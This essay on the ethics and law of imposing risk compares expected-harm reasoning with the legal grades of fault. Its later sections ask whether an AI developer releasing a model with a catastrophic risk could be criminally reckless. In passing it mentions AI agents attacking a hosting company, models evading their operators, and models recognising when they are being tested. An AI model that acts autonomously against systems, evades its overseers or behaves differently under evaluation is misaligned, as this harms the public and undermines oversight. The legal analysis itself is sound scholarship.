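Judging risks by expected value can lead to choices that many people would resist. Suppose a government that minimizes expected deaths has to accept either a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person will die or a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so it must accept the second risk, however much it wants to avoid a disaster. Or suppose it must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so it must endanger the one person. A consequentialist could answer both objections by changing the formula, for example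 by giving extra weight to disasters and to very unequal risks.

A new formula would not answer Hansson's main complaint. He compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person below with throwing it without first checking whether anybody is there. Even if the first thrower's bad aim and the busy street below the second made the chance of hitting someone the same, these would be different wrongs. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) also treats expected utility as an insufficient model of risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, expected utility leaves out facts such as who exposes whom to the risk, with what intention, and whether the exposed person knew and consented.

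Expected harm may still be a valuable measure when the options do not differ in these other respects, as Erman and Möller (2018) note in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*. An engineer choosing between two safety valves for the same plant can reasonably compare them by expected deaths.

Consequentialists might include intentions among the outcomes, so that being killed by an enemy is a worse outcome than being killed by accident. Hansson accepts that this is possible in principle, but he thinks it would still miss whatever is wrong with taking the risk, because that is not a feature of any one outcome. If the racing driver finds the junction empty, the outcome is only that he arrives a little sooner. One could add "and endangered people" to the description, but if every objection to an act can be listed among its outcomes, the claim that only outcomes matter no longer excludes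 anything.

### The argument from the grades

The law of fault seems to support Hansson. Applied to the chemical plant, the argument has four steps:

1. Each of the five managers creates the same expected harm, 0.1 deaths.
2. Courts would blame them unequally.
3. The difference in blame is morally sound.
4. So expected harm is not the whole of the moral appraisal of imposing a risk.

Two of the managers' cases don't support the argument. Consequentialists count benefits as well as harms, so they can agree that the hospital manager did nothing wrong. The unknowing manager's case raises the question of whose probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that philosophers distinguish between what a person ought to do given all the facts, given the evidence and given what he believes. The figure of 0.1 deaths assumes that somebody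 knows about the leak.

| Manager | Expected deaths, by the manager's own beliefs | By the evidence a careful manager would have had | Given that the plant leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost-cutting | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Incurious | About 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hospital | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unknowing | About 0 | About 0 | 0.1 |

A consequentialist who judges acts by the available evidence can therefore explain why the unknowing manager is innocent. The incurious manager is harder to place, because his act is as bad as the cost-cutter's when judged by the evidence but as innocent as the unknowing manager's when judged by his own beliefs. Most legal systems blame him less than the cost-cutter and more than the unknowing manager.

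The clearest comparison is between the hostile manager and the cost-cutting one. If both have read the risk figures and both save the price of the repair, every column has the same number for each of them, and any calculation of costs and benefits would also give the same result. The only difference is that he is trying to kill his rival and she is not trying to kill anyone. If the rival died, he would be guilty of murder and she would probably be guilty of manslaughter.

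### Deterrence and danger

A consequentialist can accept that the grades are sound and still judge risk by outcomes alone, because grading punishment by state of mind may be the best way to prevent harm.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, gave an explanation of this kind in 1789. He pointed out that a deliberate wrong causes more alarm than an accident, because people fear that the wrongdoer or someone like him will do it again. He also thought it useless to punish people for what they did unknowingly, since a threat can't influence someone who doesn't realise it applies to him.

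Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, developed the idea for criminal law as a whole. He argued in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (1985) that the main purpose of criminal law is to stop people from taking by force or fraud what they could have bargained for. Society gains nothing of value from theft, so the law should try to deter all of it. But careless accidents are a by-product of useful activities such as driving. Preventing them all would mean giving up those activities, so the law should only encourage people to take worthwhile precautions.

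Deterrence also helps to explain why deliberate wrongdoers go to prison while careless people usually pay. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that the state should imprison people only when fines are not enough, because prison costs society more. Suppose a man would gain $60,000 by killing a business rival and could hide the crime well enough to have only a one-in-four chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $240,000 to deter him, so if he owns only $100,000, no fine will. A careless driver gains much less and rarely plans her escape, so the prospect of paying for the damage will usually persuade her to take care.

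A person's aim also predicts what he will do next. The figure of 0.1 deaths is for a single leak. If nobody dies, the cost-cutting manager will be relieved, but the hostile manager has a reason to open the valve wider. Over a year, he may be much more dangerous than she is, even though their leaks today are identical.

Section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code fits this explanation well. A man who sticks pins in a doll to kill an enemy has the worst of the Code's mental states. But the section lets a court reduce the grade of the offence, or in extreme cases dismiss the charge, if an attempt is so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person is a serious public danger.

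Legislators who cared only about preventing harm might therefore have written grades much like the present ones, so the existence of the present grades does not refute consequentialism. But the two sets of grades would not match exactly, and the cases where they differ can test whether harm prevention explains the present ones.

One such case is carelessness that the police hardly ever detect. If glancing at a phone is worth $1 to a driver and the police catch one glance in 50,000, only a fine of more than $50,000 would deter her. An economist could object that more patrols would work better, or that such a fine might make people too frightened to drive. Both are good objections, but most people would add that she doesn't deserve such a fine for one glance, and deterrence alone cannot explain why that matters.

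Another is the case where the less blameworthy person is more dangerous. Suppose research showed that managers who put off repairs to save money nearly always do it again, but that managers with a grudge rarely endanger anyone once the grudge is over. If grades depended on future danger, the cost-cutting manager would deserve the higher one. Courts still would not convict her of murder and the manager with the grudge of manslaughter. They might keep her away from chemical plants for longer, since judges often consider danger when they choose a sentence. A determined consequentialist would accept the reversal, but I doubt many people would, because the manager with the grudge was trying to kill a man.

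Fines also create a problem for the economic explanation. In an unfinished draft, *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*, Parameswaran (2021) uses a mathematical model to compare liability for recklessness with strict liability. When punishment neither benefits nor costs society, a recklessness standard deters efficiently and strict liability does not. But if punishment benefits society, as fines may by raising money, strict liability may be better. The case for requiring a guilty mind would then depend partly on how the state punishes. Courts accept strict liability for some minor offences that lead to fines. But in England, prosecutors must prove a gross breach of duty to convict a company of corporate manslaughter, even though the company can only be fined.

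So deterrence and danger explain why grades of fault are useful, but not why the hostile manager deserves more blame than the cost-cutting manager. Step 3 still holds, unless one already believes that people deserve blame only when blaming them does some good.

### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

The argument is weaker between steps 3 and 4, because "appraisal" can refer either to an act or to the person who does it. The grades concern how much blame a person deserves, so expected outcomes might still determine whether the act was permissible.

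Many consequentialists have relied on this distinction. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that a man who saves someone from drowning does the right thing even if he only hopes to be paid. His motive affects what we think of him, but not whether he should have done it. A consequentialist can say that the hostile manager and the cost-cutting manager should both have repaired the leak, for the same reason, but that the hostile manager is the worse person for leaving it.

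The distinction also appeals to philosophers who reject consequentialism, such as T. M. Scanlon. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon considers two bombing campaigns that kill the same number of civilians. One targets a military site and kills civilians as a side effect, while in the other, terrorists kill civilians on purpose. Scanlon rejects the common view that the difference in aim is what makes only the terrorist campaign impermissible. In an earlier symposium, Scanlon and Dancy, he argued that terrorist killings are impermissible because their expected benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing. Frightening a population does not justify an exception, though destroying a military site may sometimes do so.

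Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to assess how someone else decided. When the hostile manager asks whether he may leave the leak alone, he should consider the danger to the neighbours and the cost of a repair, not his hatred of his rival. His hatred becomes relevant when other people assess his decision. According to Grover's review of *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon holds that a person's reasons rarely affect whether an act is permissible, but do affect its meaning and the blame it deserves.

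The distinction matters most when a bad person does the right thing. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the publicity. Similarly, suppose a hospital depends on the plant, so that leaving the leak alone is the right decision, but the manager leaves it only because he hopes it will kill his rival. If more patients would die were the plant closed, an inspector who learns of his motive should surely keep it running and replace him.

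A criminal court might still convict this manager if his rival died. Under the Model Penal Code, he could not rely on the patients' needs if he had never heard of the hospital, any more than a reckless manager could. English judges took a similar approach in *R v Dadson* (1850), where a constable shot and wounded a man who was running away after stealing wood. The law then allowed an officer to shoot an escaping felon if he could not catch him any other way, and the thief's earlier convictions made him a felon. But the constable did not know this, and the court upheld his conviction.

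Scanlon can explain this case, although it seems to conflict with his view. A criminal court judges the defendant's act and state of mind together, after the event. A fellow officer who knew the thief's record would have had no legal ground for stopping the shot. The conviction is a judgment about the constable, and is little evidence of what he would have been entitled to do with better information.

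Some cases are harder for the reply because a person's reason does seem to make the act itself impermissible. Suppose a city must put an incinerator in one of two districts with equal populations and equal risks. The city could choose by tossing a coin, but it picks one district because officials dislike the ethnic group living there. An American court could strike down the decision on that ground. The officials had no right to choose a district in that way, so the objection is to the decision as well as to their character.

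Consequentialists can reply that a choice made from prejudice does extra harm by insulting and excluding people. That is often true, though it is hard to say what harm an undiscovered motive does. Scanlon's view allows for such cases, because he says only that reasons rarely matter to permissibility. The incinerator case is therefore an exception and doesn't show that the grades of recklessness and negligence work in the same way. Both the hostile manager and the cost-cutting manager should have fixed the leak, whatever their reasons.

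Step 4 is therefore true when we judge people, but unproven when we judge acts. Expected harm does not fully determine how much blame a person deserves for imposing a risk. A consequentialist who accepts this concedes that moral judgment includes something other than outcomes, but can still hold that outcomes alone decide which risks people should take.

### How much the word "unjustifiable" concedes

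The definitions of recklessness and negligence also support the consequentialist. Both require an unjustifiable risk, so a court has to compare the possible harm with the reasons for risking it. Only this comparison distinguishes the hospital manager from the cost-cutting one. A person's awareness of the risk matters only once the court finds the risk unjustifiable. The grades therefore depend on weighing outcomes rather than rejecting it.

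The weighing is not always a simple comparison of totals, though. Compare two ways of creating 0.1 expected deaths and saving 0.5 expected lives:

- The hospital manager leaves the leak alone. The plant makes a medicine, and there is a 1-in-10 chance that five patients will need it and would die without it.
- A doctor secretly gives a healthy man an injection that has a 1-in-10 chance of killing him. If he dies, the doctor will use his organs to save five patients.

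The hospital manager commits no crime if the risk was reasonable. The doctor is guilty of attempted murder if the man lives and murder if he dies. They differ in what they may do as well as in how much we blame them. If the doctor asked for advice, we would tell him not to give the injection, even if the arithmetic that justifies the manager's decision also applied to his.

A consequentialist has a strong argument for a rule against doctors killing one man by injection to save five patients. Without the rule, people would be afraid to go to hospital, and doctors who trusted their own calculations would make terrible mistakes, so the rule probably saves lives overall. That may be enough to explain the rule, but it explains less convincingly what is wrong with this particular injection, since the man would have a complaint even if nobody else ever learned of it. Scanlon argues that saving five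 patients in this way does not justify an exception to the rule against killing.

The doctor's case leaves open whether numbers can sometimes matter even when someone will certainly die. The Model Penal Code's drafters thought a person could be justified in breaking a dyke and flooding a farm, knowing that the people there would drown, if this was the only way to save a town. English judges have been stricter. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy for food, although all of them might otherwise have starved.

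People who reject consequentialism can also weigh harms and benefits. Heidi Hurd's *The Deontology of Negligence* (1996) gives a deontological account of the Hand formula, meaning one based on duties, such as the duty not to kill, that do not simply depend on producing the best results. If that duty forbade every act with some chance of killing, nobody would be allowed to drive. Hansson thinks deontologists must therefore separate reasonable from unreasonable risks, and seem able to do so only by borrowing ideas such as probability and benefit from outside their theory.

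A duty-based theory is not necessarily flawed because it compares costs with risks. A parent who has promised to keep a child safe must still decide whether the child may climb a tree, and will consider how likely a fall is and what the child would gain in order to work out what the promise requires. If Hurd is right that the Hand formula can have a deontological basis, a court can compare costs with risks without committing itself to judging acts by their outcomes alone.

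Simons (2007) takes a middle position. He rejects utilitarian views that place no limits on adding up different people's gains and losses, and deontological views that forbid all trade-offs between values. He also considers people other than the injurer and the victim, so he would count the hospital's patients. But he would not let a very large number of tiny benefits justify a grave danger to one person merely because their sum was larger.

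All of these writers think outcomes matter, but the doctor's injection is evidence that outcomes are not all that matters. This evidence comes from the limits on what can justify harming someone, not from the difference between recklessness and negligence.

### Who imposes the risk on whom?

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) offers another legal argument against relying on totals, one that does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. It distinguishes two approaches to deciding who should pay for an accident. Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a person pays if the risk was not worth taking for society as a whole, roughly as in the Hand formula. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, a person pays if he exposed the victim to a greater or different danger than the victim imposed on him, unless he has an excuse.

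Flying illustrates the difference. Two aircraft in the same area endanger each other about equally, so if they collide and nobody is at fault, neither pilot owes the other compensation. But a family asleep in a house poses no danger to the pilots overhead. If an aircraft falls on the house, its owner must compensate the family, however carefully the pilot was flying. The chance of death could be 1 in a million in both cases, with only the relationship between the parties differing. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) described reciprocity as based on the principles of Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher of duty, and reasonableness as based on utilitarian criteria.

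Fletcher's principle divides the chemical plant managers differently than the grades of fault do. None of the neighbours endangers the plant, so the hospital manager would have to pay if a neighbour died, even though leaving the leak alone was justified. The unknowing manager might not have to pay, because Fletcher accepted unavoidable ignorance as an excuse.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that the one-sidedness of a risk is not a convincing moral basis for liability. He thinks two considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the activity are distributed. For example, traders might open restaurants beside an existing explosives factory, knowing the danger, because its workers will be their customers. Neither the traders nor a village that was there before the factory impose a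 comparable risk on it, so Fletcher's test treats their claims to compensation the same, but the traders' claim looks weaker.

If Slavny is right, Fletcher's principle fails, but the considerations that replace it still differ from total expected harm. Two factories could create the same expected deaths and total profit, while one shares its benefits with the people it endangers and the other sends all its benefits elsewhere. The second factory's neighbours have a stronger complaint. Consequentialists who care about fair distribution as well as the total can agree.

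Owing compensation also may not imply having done wrong. Ramakrishnan's *What Is a Tort?* (2026) contrasts the view that torts are wrongs done to a particular person with the view that tort law is a set of moral rules about who must make good a loss. If the second view is correct, the hospital manager may have to pay without having done anything wrong, and her liability is no evidence against her decision. Hurd similarly argues that those who think tort law corrects culpable wrongs should either make real culpability a condition of liability or explain why people should bear losses they caused innocently. Fletcher's principle is therefore better evidence about who should pay than about which risks are permissible.

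Hansson extends a similar idea to permission. He suggests that everybody has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right sometimes gives way, because otherwise social life would be impossible. In driving, for example, each driver accepts a risk from the others in exchange for being allowed to impose one. He applies the same reasoning to exchanges of different kinds of risk and benefit, so others may expose a person to a danger if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

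On this view, the hospital manager's decision depends partly on who the patients are. If the neighbours use the hospital, the leak may be part of a fair exchange. If the hospital serves only a distant city and the neighbours get nothing comparable in return, she needs a better reason than the number of lives saved. *Risk Ethics* describes the extremes on either side of this view. At one, any larger benefit to anyone can justify a risk, which leaves individuals with little protection. At the other, only a benefit to the exposed person can justify it, which lets a few people stop projects that a whole society needs.

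A consequentialist who gives enough weight to fair shares could reach most of Hansson's conclusions, but would find consent harder to include. Suppose two towns have identical plants, leaks and hospitals, and the residents of each use their hospital. In one town the company explained the danger and the residents voted to accept it. In the other it told nobody, although the residents would have voted the same way. The expected deaths, the benefits and their distribution are the same in both towns. The residents of the second town can still object that the company made a decision about their lives that was theirs to make.

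## Could an AI developer who knowingly runs a catastrophic risk be legally reckless?

Some AI companies are building systems that their own leaders think could kill a great many people, and the people at risk have had no more say than the residents of the second town. Suppose the chief executive of one such company believes that releasing its next model carries a 5% chance of causing a million deaths, but releases it anyway because a rival is about to launch a similar one. Under the Model Penal Code, she is reckless if the risk is substantial, she is aware of it, it is unjustifiable, and disregarding it is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.

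Courts have mostly settled what these words mean, but none appears to have applied them to an AI developer who risks catastrophe, so how they apply there is open to argument. I think this executive is reckless, though a developer with a better reason for taking the risk might not be. It would be much harder to convict the executive before anyone had died.

### Is the risk substantial?

A 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected 50,000 deaths. That risk just reaches the fixed 5% minimum in one of Simons's readings of "substantial", but it easily counts as substantial on the sliding scale that the Colorado court used in the skiing case.

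Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He thinks most people could die if it happened. He added that the figures are his subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

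With a fixed floor, a 4% risk is too small to count and a 15% risk is large enough, so the answer would depend on how many years the prosecutor added together. It would also depend on how the companies divided their work. If thirty releases a year shared the 4% equally, each would carry a risk of about 0.14%, far below the floor, even though a 0.14% chance of a million deaths is 1,400 expected deaths. The sliding scale avoids this result, which is a good reason for a court to prefer it.

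The prosecutor must also tie the risk to something the defendant did. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI would go very badly at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That estimate covers AI as a whole, not any one model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. A court would also have to consider the risk of the particular release, with its safeguards. But developers who can reduce the risk have less excuse for leaving it high.

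The developer's liability also depends on how the deaths would happen. If a model attacked a hospital's computers by itself, its developer could not blame anyone else. If a terrorist used the model to make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. Under American law, a company is guilty as an accomplice only if it meant to help the crime, and knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* gives the example of FedEx, which prosecutors charged in 2014 over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, then dropped the case four days into the trial.

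Prosecutors could avoid this problem by charging the developer with reckless homicide in its own right. Section 2.03 of the Code would then require that the deaths fall within the risk the defendant was aware of, or at least involve the same kind of harm and not be too remote or accidental. A developer that had listed weapon-making among its model's dangers could hardly argue that a death from a weapon made with the model's help was too remote.

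The risk of a smaller disaster might be easier to prove. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* imagines an AI system that hacks into a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. It describes such disasters as very unlikely but millions of times more likely than human extinction. Christiano would disagree about extinction, but the tactical point is sound, because the law of recklessness requires a risk to somebody's life, not everyone's.

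### Did the developer know?

In the cases against Ford, the evidence of what its managers knew came mostly from inside the company, but AI executives have published their worries. After a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also called building AI too fast "reckless", though not in the legal sense. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%.

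What these statements prove depends partly on who made them. In American federal courts, an employee's statement about his work is usually admissible against his employer if he made it while he worked there. That could cover Hubinger's statements, but it would not cover what Jacob Coxon has said since he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Even an admissible statement shows only what the speaker believed. If Hubinger did not decide whether to release a model, prosecutors would need evidence that someone who did shared his view, or at least had read it and taken it seriously. Amodei's essays are stronger evidence because he runs the company.

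Florida's attorney general used Christiano's statement in a September 2026 request for a court order against OpenAI, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*. As WLRN quotes it, the passage describes OpenAI as not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but Christiano wrote that "the AI industry in general, including OpenAI" is not on track. He was giving a personal view as he joined a committee that oversees safety. His statement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's managers believed before September, but better evidence that they had a serious warning from then on.

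A general fear is also different from awareness of a particular danger. Every engineer knows that dams can collapse, but an engineer who has inspected her own dam and found it sound is not disregarding a risk. Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A developer who thinks AI is dangerous but sincerely believes that the model she is releasing is safe is not reckless.

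*People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security compares with AI, shows what awareness of a particular danger looks like. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two very large dogs in their San Francisco apartment. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock and needed muzzles. The dogs had been out of control or threatened people or other animals about thirty times, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She kept walking them without muzzles, and they killed a neighbour. The trial judge thought that murder required knowing that a death was highly probable. The California Supreme Court held that knowing she was endangering somebody's life was enough, and her murder conviction eventually stood.

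The AI equivalent of those thirty incidents is a record of what a company's own models have done. Developers publish system cards, which are safety reports on particular models, and a card describing a model evading its operators would be better evidence than any forecast about AI in general. Test results can also help the defence if they gave the executive good reason to think the model was safe, but they help less if she knew the tests were unreliable. Anthropic told investors that its models may realise when they are being tested, and that this is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

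Risk disclosures to investors are usually poor evidence of what a company believes, because companies have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes that companies going public commonly disclose many risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's most alarming phrase, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", refers to advanced AI developed without enough safeguards and oversight (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). But Anthropic's admission about testing is specific, and a court could not easily treat it as boilerplate.

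In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. That is not an admission that the model was dangerous, but on Treiman's view the people in charge could be aware of a substantial risk without knowing its size, provided they thought the danger was a real possibility. The wording alone doesn't show that they thought so, because a company might use the same words about something it considered almost impossible.

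### Was there a good enough reason?

The executive's belief that the risk was worth taking is no defence, so a jury would have to weigh her reasons for going ahead. Developers give several reasons for doing so.

**The benefits could be enormous.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. Courts can consider such benefits even when they go to people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for AI partly because negligence gives more weight to these benefits.

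However, only benefits that depend on running the risk count. If a year of safety work would make the model safer, the developer gains only a year of earlier cures by refusing to wait. Suppose the model would save 100,000 lives a year, and a year's delay would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 5% to 1%. Waiting would lose 100,000 lives and prevent an expected 40,000 deaths, so on a simple count the executive should release the model now. But if the disaster would kill a billion people, waiting would prevent an expected 40 million deaths, far more than the earlier cures would. The benefits defence is therefore much weaker for the disasters that most worry the developers themselves.

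"Rivals would build it anyway" is a poor defence once a harm has happened. If two people light separate fires that merge and burn down a house, American courts usually hold both liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

The law on street racing is less favourable still. In *State v. McFadden* (1982), two men raced their cars through Des Moines. One lost control, crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car, killing himself and a six-year-old girl. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the surviving racer's manslaughter convictions for both deaths, although his car had touched neither of the others. Not all courts go so far. In *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), Pennsylvania's highest court acquitted a racer whose competitor had died trying to overtake him, because the competitor had caused his own death. But no court would have let either defendant argue that he had to drive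 at that speed because the other man did.

If courts treated AI companies like those racers, a developer might be responsible even for a disaster caused by a rival's model, because it had encouraged the rival to hurry. I doubt a court would go that far, because the racers had agreed to do something illegal, whereas commercial competition is legal and governments usually encourage it.

The argument about rivals also weakens the argument from benefits. If another company would release a similar model three months later, the executive can say that her release hardly increases the danger. By the same reasoning, it hardly increases the benefits, because the cures would arrive only three months later without her.

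Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of AI development can make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. It can publish safety techniques that others adopt, and it can attract talented people whom its competitors then try to win back by copying its practices. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

This is the strongest defence, because it resembles the defence of the engineers who were right to risk repairing the dam. A court could accept it if the facts supported it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without the company. The company's example lowers that by three percentage points by making other developers more careful, and its own models add two. The chance is then 9%, so the company has reduced the risk. But Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If the extra speed adds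 more than one point, the company has increased the risk overall.

Nobody can measure these effects with any confidence, and an executive who wants to stay in business has a motive to estimate them generously. The defence also can't work for every company at once, because they can't all be more careful than the others. It protects the executive only while her company is more careful, so skipping safety tests to launch before a rival would undermine it. In the example, she released the model because a rival was about to launch, so her reason is much closer to that of the cost-cutting manager at the chemical plant.

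The Code also has a defence, in section 3.02, for someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater evil. A defendant who was reckless in creating the situation that forced the choice cannot use it against a charge of recklessness. So a company that had recklessly helped to start a race could not rely on that race to excuse its own speed.

**Authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first.** Amodei thinks democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, and that a worldwide agreement to pause is unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Jurors would find it hard to judge this claim, which depends on secret intelligence and foreign policy. Even if they accepted it, it would justify keeping a lead over China, but not necessarily releasing a particular model before an American competitor does. Amodei himself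 wants to use the lead as time to slow down.

### If every leading company does it

To convict, a jury must find that the executive departed grossly from the conduct of a law-abiding person in her situation. She might answer that every leading AI company releases models in much the same way. Against this argument, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite the 1932 case of the tugs without radios, in which following industry custom was no defence. They argue that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may carry legal weight.

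The tug case was about ordinary negligence, and criminal recklessness requires something worse. Jurors may hesitate to call conduct a gross deviation when a whole industry behaves that way in public and the government has not stopped it. But the law compares the defendant with a law-abiding person, not with a typical AI executive. Speeding in a street race is still a deviation from that standard, even though every driver in the race does it.

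This custom is also weak evidence of good practice because it is only a few years old, a handful of competitors created it, and outsiders would bear most of the harm. The competitors have criticised it themselves. Altman agreed with Amodei that companies should slow the pace of AI development, and Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, an OpenAI official, Morgan Dwyer, said that a 1%, 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans can keep them under control, as quoted in The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. A prosecutor could use Dwyer's statements as strong evidence of what a law-abiding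 developer would do. The defence would answer that these people want the whole industry to slow down together, and could still think it useless to slow down alone.

The size of the shortfall matters as well. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the chance of a million deaths from 5% to 4%. That would prevent an expected 10,000 deaths, or $100 billion of harm if a court values a life at $10 million. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus by the blogger thezvi. If a company that size lost a whole quarter's revenue, the delay would cost about 17% of the value of the harm prevented. That is close to the ratio for the first filter at the chemical plant, where leaving the filter out was negligent but not obviously worse. But a delay would actually cost far less, since the company would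 keep selling its existing models. If it lost only $1 billion, the ratio would be 1%, the same as for the firm that refused to spend $1 on each heater.

### Before anybody has died

Until a disaster happens, the only general offence that could apply is reckless endangerment, and whether it applies may depend on which state prosecutes. California, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has no general reckless endangerment offence. New York has two, and the more serious is a felony that requires creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life. A New York prosecutor would have to argue that a decision made in San Francisco had endangered people in New York.

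People who want to stop AI companies have asked whether endangerment law already forbids what the companies do. In one online discussion, a writer who is not a lawyer compared the developers to someone who builds a bridge from poor materials or keeps a dangerous animal without proper restraints. People who knew more about the law were pessimistic. They thought American courts were reluctant to speculate about what might kill people, and more willing to stop conduct that closely resembles something that already has. The writer noted that it isn't clear how close the resemblance must be. A court that has punished a car chase will presumably punish a van chase or a boat chase, but nothing like a runaway AI system has killed anyone yet. The writer still thought such a case could be won if the risks became widely known and accepted.

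Judges have some reason for this reluctance. Everyone knows that speeding through a red light kills people, even without statistics on a particular junction. But experts disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic danger at all, and the prosecutor has to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt. The executive's belief in the danger would be evidence, but a jury might conclude that she was mistaken.

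Whether a finished model would act against its operators in certain conditions may be a fixed fact about it, like whether a gun is loaded. If the model turns out to be harmless, its developer could argue, under a rule like Pennsylvania's on unloaded guns, that there was never any danger. But Amodei says that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside these models, so a court might never find out. It would do better to ask what the evidence showed when the company released the model, as courts do with a driver who could not see the side street. It is unclear which approach courts would take.

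Prosecutors have been cautious even after a death. Just Security describes a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Charging a developer whose model had caused no deaths would be more ambitious. The nonprofit groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 relied on civil law instead, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

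### The worried executive and the sceptic

Suppose a second executive releases an identical model, sincerely believing there is no danger. He cannot be reckless under the Code, so the worst crime he could be guilty of is negligent homicide, which requires a death and carries at most five years in prison. The executive who believed in the danger and warned the public about it could face ten years, or life if a jury found extreme indifference.

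The developer who warned about her model is at fault for releasing it, and she would be just as reckless if she had kept her fears to herself. The law may seem to punish the wrong person, since the two models are equally dangerous and she told everyone the truth as she saw it. But she could have avoided the harm by acting on what she believed, an opportunity the other developer did not have. For the same reason, a driver who sees a pedestrian and keeps going is worse than one who never sees him.

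The sceptic's liability depends largely on why they see no danger. The table below assumes that all five executives release the same model, and it uses the Code's offences.

| Executive | What the executive believes | If a million people die | If nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, with a poor reason | 5% chance of disaster; wants to beat a rival | Manslaughter or murder | Reckless endangerment |
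| Worried, with a good reason | 5% chance of disaster; release removes a greater danger | No crime | No crime |
| Evasive | Strongly suspects a danger and cancels the tests | Manslaughter or murder | Reckless endangerment |
| Careless sceptic | No danger; has never looked at the evidence | Negligent homicide, if the lapse was gross | No crime |
| Careful sceptic | No danger, after studying the evidence | Probably no crime | No crime |

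An executive who worries about the risk can therefore be less culpable than one who doubts it. If she released the model to reduce a greater risk and took every precaution she could, she has committed no crime. A sceptic who dismissed his own engineers' reports may have committed one, and he could even count as reckless in tort, where the definition of recklessness is wider.

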